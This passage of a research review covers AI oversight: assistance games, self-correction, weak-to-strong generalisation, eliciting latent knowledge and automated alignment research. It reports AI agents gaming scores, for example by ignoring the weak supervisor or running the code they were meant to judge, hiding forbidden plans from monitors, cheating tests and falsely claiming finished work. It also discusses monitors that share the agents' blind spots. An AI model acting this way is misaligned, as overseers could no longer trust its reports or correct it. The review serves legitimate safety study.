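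These learners were simple formulas standing in for people, and the options never changed. One of the researchers later wrote, in *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, that the setting may be too simplified to be interesting, though the need to model a person's learning remained one of the paper's main contributions. That need applies to raters too. Somebody who has labelled only a few answers about tenancy law may still be working out what makes one good, and an AI that treats her early labels as settled preferences will preserve opinions she is about to abandon. The results also suggest that an exact model of a person's learning is not always necessary, since a robot trained for the first learner in the table also helped the next three.

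### Assistance games with real people

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only for toy problems, typically with ten or fewer possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues created an assistance game in the video game Minecraft, where a person and an assistant build a house together. Only the person sees the blueprint, and there are more than 10^400 possible houses. Correctly placing or removing a block earns 1 point, and each mistake loses 1.

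A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this because most of the assistant's early guesses about where to put a block were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The researchers' algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. One part of its neural network predicts what the finished house looks like, another predicts the person's next action, and a search procedure uses both to plan ahead. The resulting assistant built about 26% of the house when working with a simulated person and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a skilled human helper built about 3%.

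The choice of simulated person greatly affected how well the assistants performed. The researchers tried eight, including two that built houses as efficiently as they could, one of them with some randomness. These two finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. They predicted real people's actions badly, and assistants that trained with them performed worst. The best results came from simulated people that combined planning with imitation of real players. They imitated recordings of only five people, who built 18 houses between them.

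Sixteen participants then built a house four times, in varying order: once alone, once with each of two AI assistants, and once with an expert human helper. They rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained one and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. Several noticed that it learned from corrections. When a participant removed one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove others like them.

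This is the best evidence so far that an assistant can work out a complicated goal from a person's actions and be useful while still unsure of it. It is weaker evidence about mistaken supervisors, because every participant could see the blueprint and could hardly be wrong about what she wanted. The study also did not compare the assistant with one trained by full RLHF, which would have been hard to apply to the game.

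Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in a similar way. One language model would play a person with a task, and another would judge whether the conversation had completed it. A chatbot that fooled the first model would still get a low score from the second, which is given the task. But the judge would have to detect problems that the simulated person missed. If both missed made-up notice periods, the chatbot would have the same incentive to invent them as under RLHF.

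#### How well could the two sides ever do?

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how close a person and an assistant can come to perfect teamwork if they have to develop their own signals over many rounds. In each round the person has a new preference, she acts, and the assistant responds after seeing only her action. Her action both earns reward directly and signals to the assistant what she wants.

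With just ten preferences and five actions for each player, there are about 30 billion possible joint strategies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give the first efficient methods with a proven guarantee. Over many rounds, the pair's average reward will approach or exceed 63% of what the best fixed joint strategy would have earned. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a higher percentage in every such game, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. This limit applies to the worst case, so perfect results are still possible in special cases like the block game.

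The guarantee holds only if the person follows a prescribed learning algorithm of her own, which rarely changes its strategy so that the assistant can keep up. It also assumes that the assistant sees the true reward after every round. A chatbot sees only clicks and comments, which can be wrong.

### What developers tell their models to do

AI companies have to give their models some rule for when to ask, defer or disagree before the theory is settled. The published rules of Anthropic and OpenAI both distinguish between saying that a person is wrong and acting against her decision.

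The version of Claude's constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 asks Claude to tell the people it works for when a plan seems mistaken, while respecting their right to make the final decision. Claude may object openly and may refuse to take part in something it considers seriously wrong, but it may not resist correction by deceiving people, sabotaging work or evading attempts to retrain it or shut it down.

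Anthropic's reasons closely match the worry about misplaced confidence. Training is imperfect, so a model could have mistaken beliefs or values without knowing it. Even if Claude were confident and right, people would not have the evidence to know that, and Anthropic wants them to be able to trust Claude anyway. The constitution accepts that good outcomes will sometimes be lost as a result.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave, focuses more on everyday conversations. Under the February 2025 version, if a conversation seems to be heading away from the user's long-term goals, the model should say so briefly and respectfully. Once the user understands the concern, the model should respect her decision. It should also correct factual errors rather than flatter the user, and weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking a question.

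In the off-switch example, a rule against overriding people lowers the score by 1 point when the AI's 90% confidence is justified (7 instead of 8) and raises it by 2 when the true probability is 60% (4 instead of 2). The rule protects people because it does not depend on how sure the AI is. Its disadvantage would grow if AI systems became much more reliable than their supervisors and could demonstrate that reliability, and the rule offers no protection if a model fails to follow it.

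Voicing disagreement can also affect the supervisor's accuracy. Suppose 60% of the actions an AI proposes are good, and it argues for all of them. If its arguments lead her to approve 95% of the good actions instead of 80%, but also 50% of the bad ones instead of 20%, her decisions get worse overall, and deferring to her is worth 3.7 instead of 4. As in the fact-checking experiment, the AI would probably do better to show her something she can check, such as the clause in the tenant's contract, than to tell her how confident it is.

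## Can a model correct its own errors and those it was taught?

The tenant's chatbot could check its letter for mistakes before showing it to her. Developers would like to use this ability in training too, by having a model criticise its own answers and learn from the improved versions. They also hope that a model that knows more than its supervisors will learn what the supervisors meant to teach and ignore their mistakes. Success at one of these tasks is little evidence of success at the others. A chatbot that can fix a mistake in a letter may still have learned from its raters that longer letters are better, and so leave an overlong letter as it is.

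### Revising an answer

The simplest form of self-correction is to ask a model to review what it has just written. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models struggled to correct their answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback, and sometimes did worse after trying. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites a survey by Kamoi and colleagues that found no earlier work in which feedback from a prompted model led to successful self-correction, except on tasks unusually well suited to it.

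Some simple arithmetic shows why a review can do harm. Suppose a model is right on a share a of questions, and its review spoils a share b of the right answers and repairs a share c of the wrong ones. Its accuracy afterwards is:

new accuracy = a × (1 − b) + (1 − a) × c

If a model starts at 80% accuracy (a) and its review spoils 10% of its right answers (b) and corrects 30% of its wrong ones (c), accuracy falls to 78%, even though the correction rate is three times the spoiling rate. To break even, it would have to be four times as high. A more accurate model needs a more reliable review, and for one that starts at 95% the correction rate would have to be nineteen times the spoiling rate.

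Outside feedback can improve both rates. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) lists people, tools and other models as sources of such feedback. If a chatbot writes a program and runs it against sound tests, a correct program will pass and the chatbot can leave it alone. That brings b to zero, and accuracy in the example rises to 86% even if c stays at 30%. A failed test also helps to locate the fault, which should raise c. But tests can only reveal the faults they cover. For a letter about a lease, the chatbot could look up the notice period in the statute, but only if it recognises that the period needs checking.

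#### Errors that models miss in their own text

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because it fails to use it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) distinguished between these explanations by placing the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer, which the model then continued. One model corrected a user's claim that 1 + 1 = 3, explaining that the answer was 2, but stopped without correcting the same claim when it appeared in its own answer.

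Tsui measures the difference with this formula:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model recovers from 60% of a user's errors but from only 21% of the same errors in its own text, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. Fourteen open models averaged 64.5% on problems ranging from trivial sums to competition mathematics. None of them were reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before answering. Two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%.

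Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. The table shows how often some of the models reached the right answer after an error in their own text.

| Model | Unaided | After "Wait" | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

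Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In several popular collections of example answers, the typical answer contains no word such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. This is partly because people prefer polished answers to ones that go wrong and recover. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical answer contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training a small model on 5,306 answers of this kind reduced its blind spot by 76.0%, which supports the explanation. Although most of those answers were not about mathematics, they improved the model's mathematics, so they probably taught it a habit of correcting itself rather than new facts.

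In two small models, Tsui also found that internal activity differed consistently depending on whether the model read an error in the user's message or in its own answer. Shifting the activity towards the pattern for errors in the user's message made the models correct more of their own errors. Adding "Wait" hardly changed this part of the activity, so it must work in some other way. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that earlier work on self-correction does not formally explain why writing an error makes a model less able to detect it.

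Most planted errors are ones the model would not have made itself, so the 64.5% does not measure how often models miss their real mistakes. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as somebody else's. The models then caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have been unable to recognise the rest in anybody's text.

This limits how much a new session can help. *Cross-Context Review* proposes that a model review its work in a new session, where the draft looks like text from outside. Passing the draft to another copy of the model would have a similar effect. Either could help a model use information it has already learned, but a chatbot that has learned the wrong notice period will still get it wrong in the new session.

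### Training on a model's own critiques

When a model reviews its answer at the time of use, it improves only that answer. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which uses a model's reviews to change how it answers in future. The method applies a "constitution", a list of principles written by people, in two stages. Suppose a landlord asks the model how to get a tenant out by the weekend.

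1. The model writes a draft, which suggests changing the locks while she is at work.
2. Given a principle, such as not helping with illegal acts, the model criticises its draft. It writes that a lockout of this kind would be an illegal eviction.
3. The model revises the draft to explain the lawful procedure. It can repeat the critique and revision with other principles.
4. Developers train the model on the revised answers, so that it learns to give such answers straight away.
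5. The trained model then writes two answers to each of many new requests, and an AI judge chooses the one that better follows a principle.
6. Developers fit a reward model to these choices and use it for reinforcement learning, as in RLHF.

People still decide the principles, but they no longer have to label every harmful answer, and anyone can read the principles and object to them. The original method still used some human labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that it begins with a model that has already been through RLHF.

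#### When the critic shares the error

A model that reviews its own answers may miss errors that come from its own false beliefs. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 answers wrong, and a reviewer with different gaps in its knowledge misses 30% of those errors, leaving 6. If the model instead reviews itself, and half of its errors come from one false belief, such as the belief that three months' notice applies everywhere, it will miss all 10 of those. If it also misses 30% of the others, 13 errors will remain. Training on the reviewed answers then teaches the model those 13 errors again. Having five copies of the model vote would not correct the false belief, because all five hold it.

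A different model can help correct only the errors it doesn't share, and models trained on similar text may share many. A written principle does not solve the problem either, because a model has to interpret it. Gemma's choices rewarded sycophancy even when it was applying Claude's constitution, and a critic built from Gemma would probably have found nothing wrong with those choices.

Developers therefore have good reason to combine self-generated training data with a signal from outside the model. They train reasoning models on problems with known answers, so a faulty argument that leads to a wrong answer earns no reward, even if the model would judge it convincing. Tsui credits this training with teaching models to notice errors and backtrack. For tasks without known answers, the outside signal usually comes from people or another model, which raises the question of whether a model can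 learn more from them than they know.

### Learning more than the supervisor knows

Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, studied this question by letting a weak AI model play the part of the human supervisor. They trained a small model on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on the small model's labels. For comparison, they also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels, and its accuracy is the ceiling. A student that becomes more accurate than its supervisor shows weak-to-strong generalisation. They measure how much of the possible improvement it achieves:

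recovered share = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 74%, the recovered share is 14/20, or 0.7. EleutherAI, a research group, points out in its account of the measure that a student recovers 0 if it copies its supervisor perfectly, including the errors. If the student does worse than its supervisor, the share is negative.

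The student models, from the GPT-4 family, nearly always did better than their supervisors, but how much better depended on the task.

| Task | Recovered share with ordinary training | What increased it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the weakest supervisors, but over 40% in some cases where the two models were closer in size | Training a series of models, each slightly larger than the last |
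| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | First training the student on the text of the answers, without the preferences |

The weak result on preferences matters most for oversight, because a reward model does the same task. Even a student with a perfect score would have learned the raters' biases along with their good judgements, because the "correct" labels were people's comparisons.

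#### Random mistakes and mistakes with a pattern

Suppose a supervisor marks 1,000 answers about leases as good or bad, and 600 of the marks are right. If her mistakes are random, nothing about an answer predicts them, so no general rule matches her marks better than "good if the answer states the law correctly", which matches about 600. A model that can already distinguish correct from incorrect statements of law can learn this rule from her marks and then judge new answers better than she does.

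Now suppose she marks long answers as good and short ones as bad, and is again right 600 times. The rule "good if long" matches all 1,000 marks, while the rule about the law still matches 600. The more closely the student fits her marks, the more it will judge by length, until its accuracy falls to her 60% and its recovered share falls to zero.

The rule a student model learns first depends on its inductive bias, the assumptions it uses to generalise. A large model trained on a great deal of text may learn correct law more easily than some odd habit of a smaller model, which helps it ignore the habit. But a preference for length or a confident tone is also easy to learn, and human raters have these biases.

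The experiments showed signs of both effects. In many cases, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right 60% of the time and the student agrees with it 75% of the time, the student must have copied its errors on at least 15% of the questions. But larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to copy them. On the preference task, the accuracy of students much larger than their supervisors often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. These students seem to have learned the task first and their supervisors' errors afterwards.

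The confidence reward works against this by encouraging the student to keep a prediction it is confident in, even if the label differs. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the reward raised the typical recovered share on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%, and the student copied fewer mistakes. On some tasks it helped little or did harm, particularly when the two models were similar in size. It also risks preventing correct labels from fixing the student's confident errors.

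#### Would it work with human supervisors?

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, because they learn from human text, so they may copy human errors more easily than the GPT-4 models copied a small model's errors. Second, the students had probably seen text resembling many of the tasks during their original training, and knowledge that no one has written down could be harder to draw out.

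Later work has found other limits. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), researchers tested image models on pictures that differed from the supervisor's training images. The student did worse than its weak supervisor for 11 of 19 kinds of distortion. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports that chat models improved more when student and supervisor were close in size, which is discouraging for people who hope to supervise far more capable systems. According to the theory in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a good result requires a fairly accurate supervisor whose confidence matches its accuracy, and a student that does not train on the supervisor's labels for too long.

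#### Teaching with easy problems

Another option is to collect labels only where supervisors are reliable. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, using competition mathematics problems graded from level 1 to level 5. They treated levels 1 to 3 as problems that people can supervise and withheld the solutions to levels 4 and 5.

Sun and colleagues expected the ability to judge solutions to carry over to harder problems better than the ability to produce them. They trained a reward model to check solutions to the easy problems, both step by step and as a whole, and then used it to choose among many attempted solutions. The test problems came from all five levels. Models with 34 billion parameters, trained to imitate solutions to easy problems, got 25% to 32% of them right with a single attempt, and 43% to 46% when the researchers took the most common of 256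 answers. Choosing among 1,024 answers with the help of the reward model raised the best result to 52.5%, although some of that gain may come from the larger number of attempts. The researchers also used the reward model for reinforcement learning, and the resulting model did better on problems of every level than models trained by imitation or by rewarding correct final answers.

Mathematics suits this approach because the same rules determine whether a step is valid in easy and hard problems. In tenancy law, hard questions can require different checks. A reward model trained on questions about ordinary notice periods might learn to check that an answer cites the right statute, which is not enough when two statutes conflict. To find out whether the reward model still worked on hard questions, the developer would also need correct answers to some of them.

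### Drawing out answers without labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, went further and did without the supervisor's labels. They worked with pretrained models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training. Such a model may already have an idea of what makes an answer true or helpful, so the researchers searched for the set of labels that fits together best in the model's own view:

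score = α × (how well the labels predict one another) − (number of contradictions)

The first part of the score is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives each label when it sees all the others. If the model gives each of four labels a probability of 90%, the sum is 4 × ln 0.9 = −0.42. At 50% each, it is −2.77. The number α sets how much this part counts. The second part penalises contradictions to rule out trivial solutions, such as calling everything true. For example, A cannot be better than B while B is better than A. The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds and revises labels one at a time, and usually keeps the changes that raise the score.

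The researchers then trained models on the labels they had found.

| Task | Accuracy after training on labels from the search | Accuracy after training on other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematical solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (answer key) |
| Is this claim true? | 90.9% | 92.0% (answer key) |
| Which answer is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (human raters) |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (answer key) |

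On the last task, people were right only about 60% of the time, so the model was not relying on their judgement. In the third row, the human training labels came from one rater per question, while the test labels came from a majority vote of four. The search therefore did better than individual raters' labels, but any bias that most raters shared would have counted as correct.

Wen and colleagues also trained a version of Claude Sonnet 4 with a reward model based on such labels. On average it scored as well as a version that used Anthropic's production human labels, doing better on conversation and safety but worse on mathematics and coding. Another of Anthropic's reward models produced these scores, so the comparison shows only how that model scored the two versions.

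The method can only find concepts that the model already has. To show this, the researchers invented a person who prefers poems that mention the sun, and asked the model only which poem was better. It did no better than chance, because its concept of a good poem doesn't involve the sun. A supervisor with unusual but sincere preferences would likewise have to tell the model about them.

Labels can also be consistent with each other and still be wrong. Everything the model has learned about tenancy law might fit the false notice period. The labels from the search led to better results than randomly altered labels of equal accuracy, and Wen and colleagues suspect that this is because the search's labels match the model's own understanding. If so, the remaining mistakes probably fit that understanding too, and making the labels more consistent will not expose them. *Self-Improvement as Coherence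 Optimization* (2026) offers theoretical support, explaining the success of such methods by their preference for labels that come naturally to the pretrained model. That preference is a good guide where the model has learned the right patterns from its data.

Wen and colleagues suggest keeping people involved by using the method with a constitution. People would write each principle, the search would label which answers follow it, and people would check that the model had understood the principle as they intended.

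### AI agents as alignment researchers

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for weak-to-strong training methods that would raise the recovered share. Two human researchers had spent seven days on four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work.

The best method also recovered 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, neither of which the agents had worked on. The second-best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems, it found no statistically significant improvement. The agents could submit each idea and see its score, but calculating that score requires the correct answers, which nobody would have for tasks that people cannot judge.

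Some agents tried to raise the score without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak supervisor and told the student to choose that answer. Another ran the programs it was supposed to judge and read off the results. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries.

#### Repairing ten known faults

Other agents have worked on faults in a model's behaviour. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) introduced an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and some other failures with little human help. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested a more elaborate system on ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and concealing uncertainty. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods,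 tried them on a small open model and saw one another's results. They could not train the small model on a stronger model's outputs. Because 74% of their methods used the small model's own answers, it was largely learning from itself, with an outside score to show which methods worked.

People chose the ten faults and three to five public benchmarks for each. A separate program scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the model's original score and a perfect score, then took the geometric mean across the benchmarks. With three benchmarks, closing 60%, 60% and 30% of the gap gives 48%, while closing 60%, 60% and 0% gives 0, so an agent could not succeed by improving on only some of them. The researchers then tested the leading methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents difficult conversations and another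 judges the replies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was used for both roles.

Chen and colleagues contrast this with research that depends on fallible human judgement, because here repairs are tested against a benchmark. But the tests still depend on judgement, since people selected and inspected the benchmarks and an AI judge marks the answers for some of them. If that judge wrongly scored confident refusals to answer as honest, the agents would learn to produce them.

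By these measures, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. The leading method beat the original model on the unseen benchmark for all ten faults, and the methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The audits showed improvement in almost every case. Optimising for a single benchmark did not produce a repair that generalised, which suggests the variety of tests mattered.

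The requirement that methods preserve a model's other abilities was loose, because the tests were too small to distinguish a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points from chance. The best methods met it even though they lowered the models' scores for following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

#### How did human researchers compare?

Twenty-eight researchers with AI safety experience, who had up to eight hours each, also submitted 30 proposals to the study. The proposals covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for people, but the figure for people is an average of six proposals. The agents' best method was 20% better than the best of the six.

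Even this smaller advantage is hard to interpret. The agents could see how each attempt scored and try again, while people submitted an idea and never learned the result. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison between agents and people. A fairer test would give people the same scores and as many attempts as they had time for. The agents did no better when they started from a human proposal, so human ideas were not obviously what the agents lacked.

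#### The checker and the cheat

One monitor read the agents' code before each trial. A second monitor searched the records afterwards and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent had rerun the same method, hoping to score higher by luck. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the 39 became the reported method for any fault.

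Both monitors were based on Claude Opus 4.8, like the agents, so they may have overlooked the same things. The study has no independent count of what they missed. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitors caught most of the cheating, because the agents still tend to write down what they are doing, but it adds that future models might not.

In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to repair an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Because Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score, Petri was no longer an independent test. Such audits can also miss serious faults. Anthropic reported in its assessment of several cybersecurity incidents involving its models that its audits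 before release had given no warning of misalignment that severe.

Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to faults that people already know how to measure, so it does not cover research tasks with no clear test of success. They also did not test whether the repairs would last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, during which a model could relearn the same faults.

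## What should count as correct when an AI and its supervisors disagree?

The agents that repaired faults in a model could tell whether a repair had worked because people had chosen benchmarks in advance. When an AI disagrees with its supervisors, there is often no benchmark, so people first have to decide what would make either side right. The standard could be what supervisors approve, what they would approve after careful reflection, what is true or works, or what a fair procedure decides.

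### One answer, four verdicts

Suppose a man with a worn knee asks a chatbot whether to have an operation. The chatbot replies that exercise would probably help him as much, with less risk. Most raters prefer another answer, which recommends the operation, because it sounds more decisive. Current medical guidelines also favour operating. Three years later, a large trial finds that patients who exercised did as well as those who had the operation.

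| Standard | Which answer was correct? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What supervisors approve | The operation | Most raters chose it |
| What they would approve on considered judgement | It depends on what they would know | The evidence available at the time might have left them divided, but the later trial would have convinced them |
| What is true or works | Exercise | The trial found no benefit from operating |
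| What a fair procedure decides | The operation | Patients, doctors and regulators had agreed that chatbots should follow current guidelines |

Supervisors' approval is the easiest standard to apply, but it means they can never be wrong. Their considered judgement allows for mistakes, but someone has to decide what information they are assumed to have. If they have everything that anyone will ever discover, their considered judgement is almost the same as the truth on a question like this one. If they have only what people knew at the time, they may reject a true answer even when they are well informed.

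A different problem with judging by results is that hindsight doesn't show whether the chatbot had good reasons for its answer or guessed. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, compares this with negligence law, which bases fault on what people could have known beforehand. If an AI had invented the design behind today's language models in 2000, exactly as its users wished, and those models later did great harm, the AI would count as misaligned all along under a purely backward-looking test. Großmann therefore wants people to set the standard before they see the outcome.

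One way to tell whether an AI is guessing is to score many of its predictions together. If a chatbot says that a hundred treatments each have a 70% chance of working and about seventy do, it probably wasn't guessing. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, recommend judging factual accuracy by such records instead of by raters' approval.

A fair procedure gives people a reason to accept a decision they dislike and a way to change it later, and nobody has to claim that the decision is true. The agreed rule could also let the chatbot follow the guidelines in its recommendation while telling the patient that some evidence conflicts with them.

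#### Where the facts run out

The dispute about the knee was factual, so a trial could settle it. Suppose the trial had instead found that the operation relieves pain 3 months sooner but causes a serious complication in 2% of patients. One patient thinks the complication would be as bad as 100 months of knee pain, so he counts the 2% risk as equal to 2 months of pain and has the operation. Another thinks it would be as bad as 200 months, so he counts the risk as equal to 4 months and refuses. They agree on every fact, and no further trial could show that either of them is wrong.

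Even a standard based on results requires someone to choose which results matter. Kazeev and Phan would judge medical advice by clinical outcomes, but they would choose those outcomes according to the user's goal. When people disagree about the goal, Kazeev and Phan regard the disagreement as a legitimate difference of values.

To find out whether a dispute is about facts or values, an AI can ask whether it would continue if both sides accepted the same facts. This is hard to judge because people's beliefs and values affect each other. Research that Kazeev and Phan cite found that people consider a claim more probable when it suits their ideology. A rater who dislikes surgery may therefore overestimate its complication rate. The AI could ask her separately how likely a complication is and how bad it would be. Evidence can correct her estimate of the likelihood, but the AI has no better authority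 on how bad a complication would be than the person who would have to live with it.

When a supervisor chooses between two answers, the choice combines both questions. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. An AI trained on preferences in this way cannot easily tell which part of a supervisor's preference it may correct.

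### Does an AI report what it knows or what people will believe?

When a fact would settle a dispute, supervisors may want to ask the AI what it has found out. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why training on human judgements may not produce an honest reply. Its example is an AI that protects a diamond by operating a building full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the security camera will show if a plan is carried out. People watch the predicted video and approve the plan if the diamond looks safe. But some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might replace the diamond with a convincing fake.

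To predict the video correctly, the predictor must in some sense have worked out that the fake will be there. The developers therefore add a second part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer. At least two very different reporters would do well in this training:

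- A direct translator converts the predictor's picture of events into human terms. If a fake has replaced the diamond, it answers no.
- A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe. It answers yes.

In simple cases, people believe the truth, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. They differ only when people are fooled, which is when people most need the reporter. Mistaken labels make matters worse because training then favours the human simulator, which reproduces the mistakes. The same problem arose with the supervisor who marked answers by their length.

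Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to collect labels that would separate the two. The table lists three of them and an idea from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* for changing what training rewards.

| Proposal | Why it might help | How a bad reporter could still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted person runs the building, tries to fool other people, and labels what really happened | The labels include cases that deceive observers | It simulates somebody who checks for every trick that people could invent |
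| AI assistants teach this person new science first | The labels include tricks that people could not have found alone | It simulates the best-informed person that the available computing power can produce, who may still know less than the predictor |
| People adopt whichever model of the world predicts best | They would understand as much as the predictor | It may not need to do anything, because the best model may have no concept of a diamond and people could not use it to label the cases |
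| Training rewards answers that are harder to predict | A simulator's answers follow from what people see | It uses the predictor's internal state like dice, to pick one of the possibilities that fit the video |

These arguments concern the worst case. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible way for it to fail, and say it is not obvious which reporter ordinary training would produce. A direct translator might even be easier to learn, since the predictor already does most of the computation it needs. But a developer who sees only correct answers in training cannot tell which reporter she has. Searching for mutually consistent answers, as Wen and colleagues did, may not settle the question either, because a description of what people would believe can be as consistent as a description of the truth.

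The same doubt applies to the chatbot answering the patient's question. If its training rewards it for agreeing with doctors, it may learn to report either the medical evidence or what doctors think. Nobody would notice the difference until the doctors' views conflicted with the evidence.

### When AI does the safety research

If supervisors cannot rely on an AI's reports, they have to judge its work themselves. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that this could go badly wrong when the work is alignment research, one of the most important uses of AI agents. A leading plan for aligning AI systems far more capable than people is to give agents more and more of this research. Each generation of agents would help people estimate the probability that the next one is scheming. If the risk looked low enough, the developer would deploy the new model, which would help assess its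 successor.

Making that estimate involves what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. A task is fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success, and hard to supervise if people make systematic errors when judging the result. Spotting a bus in a photograph is fuzzy but easy to supervise, because people can do it reliably without being able to define a bus. It is much harder to judge how well a laboratory test of honesty predicts how a model will behave after release. Researchers cannot release a dangerous model to find out, so they have to rely on such indirect evidence.

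The final estimate can be wrong even if every study is correct within its stated uncertainty, because studies that share an assumption can all mislead at once. If the assumption has a 10% chance of being false, adding more studies that depend on it does not reduce that risk. Adding one study that avoids it, with its own independent 10% chance of being misleading, would reduce the chance that all the evidence misleads to 1%. But it is hard to know which studies are independent. A group of studies can share a weakness that comparing any two of them would not reveal, and a new ability in the model can make many of them fail together.

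People make such mistakes too, but the paper gives several reasons why they may be harder to catch in research by AI agents:

- Training rewards agents for work that people approve, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones people miss.
- Agents make unfamiliar mistakes. One might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of a test to the model taking it.
- Copies of an agent have the same training, so they may all make the same error.
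- Agents can produce more research than people have time to check, and some of it may use arguments that people cannot follow.

AI models already misreport their work when a task is too hard for them. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in another evaluation GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People can still catch many of these errors fairly easily, so the figures don't show that reviewers will miss them.

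#### The proposed remedies and the best reply

One remedy is to train agents on an easier task and rely on the skill carrying over to the harder one. For example, an agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become better at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent will learn to predict something else. And people can confirm that the skill has carried over only if they can judge the new tests.

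The alternative is better oversight, which would have to combine uncertain and related findings as well as split up the work. Debate, for instance, gives the judge a chain of argument but no method for weighing twenty overlapping experiments. The paper suggests borrowing a method from safety engineering that maps which pieces of evidence depend on one another. Agents could also condense a large body of research into a few new experiments for people to check. Another agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from those experiments alone, to test how much of the research the experiments had captured.

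Researchers can test such methods where somebody knows the right answer. They could give non-experts tasks that experts can judge, or have agents work on finished research projects without seeing the results. One team could also hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team could try to find them with AI help.

The best reply to the argument starts from two points the paper concedes: later research usually exposes mistakes, and splitting a task can still help. Defenders of automation could add that human researchers also share biases and work to deadlines, so automated research should fairly be compared with theirs rather than with perfect research. Developers could limit agents to tasks with measurable results, such as Chen and colleagues' repairs, and leave the final assessment to people.

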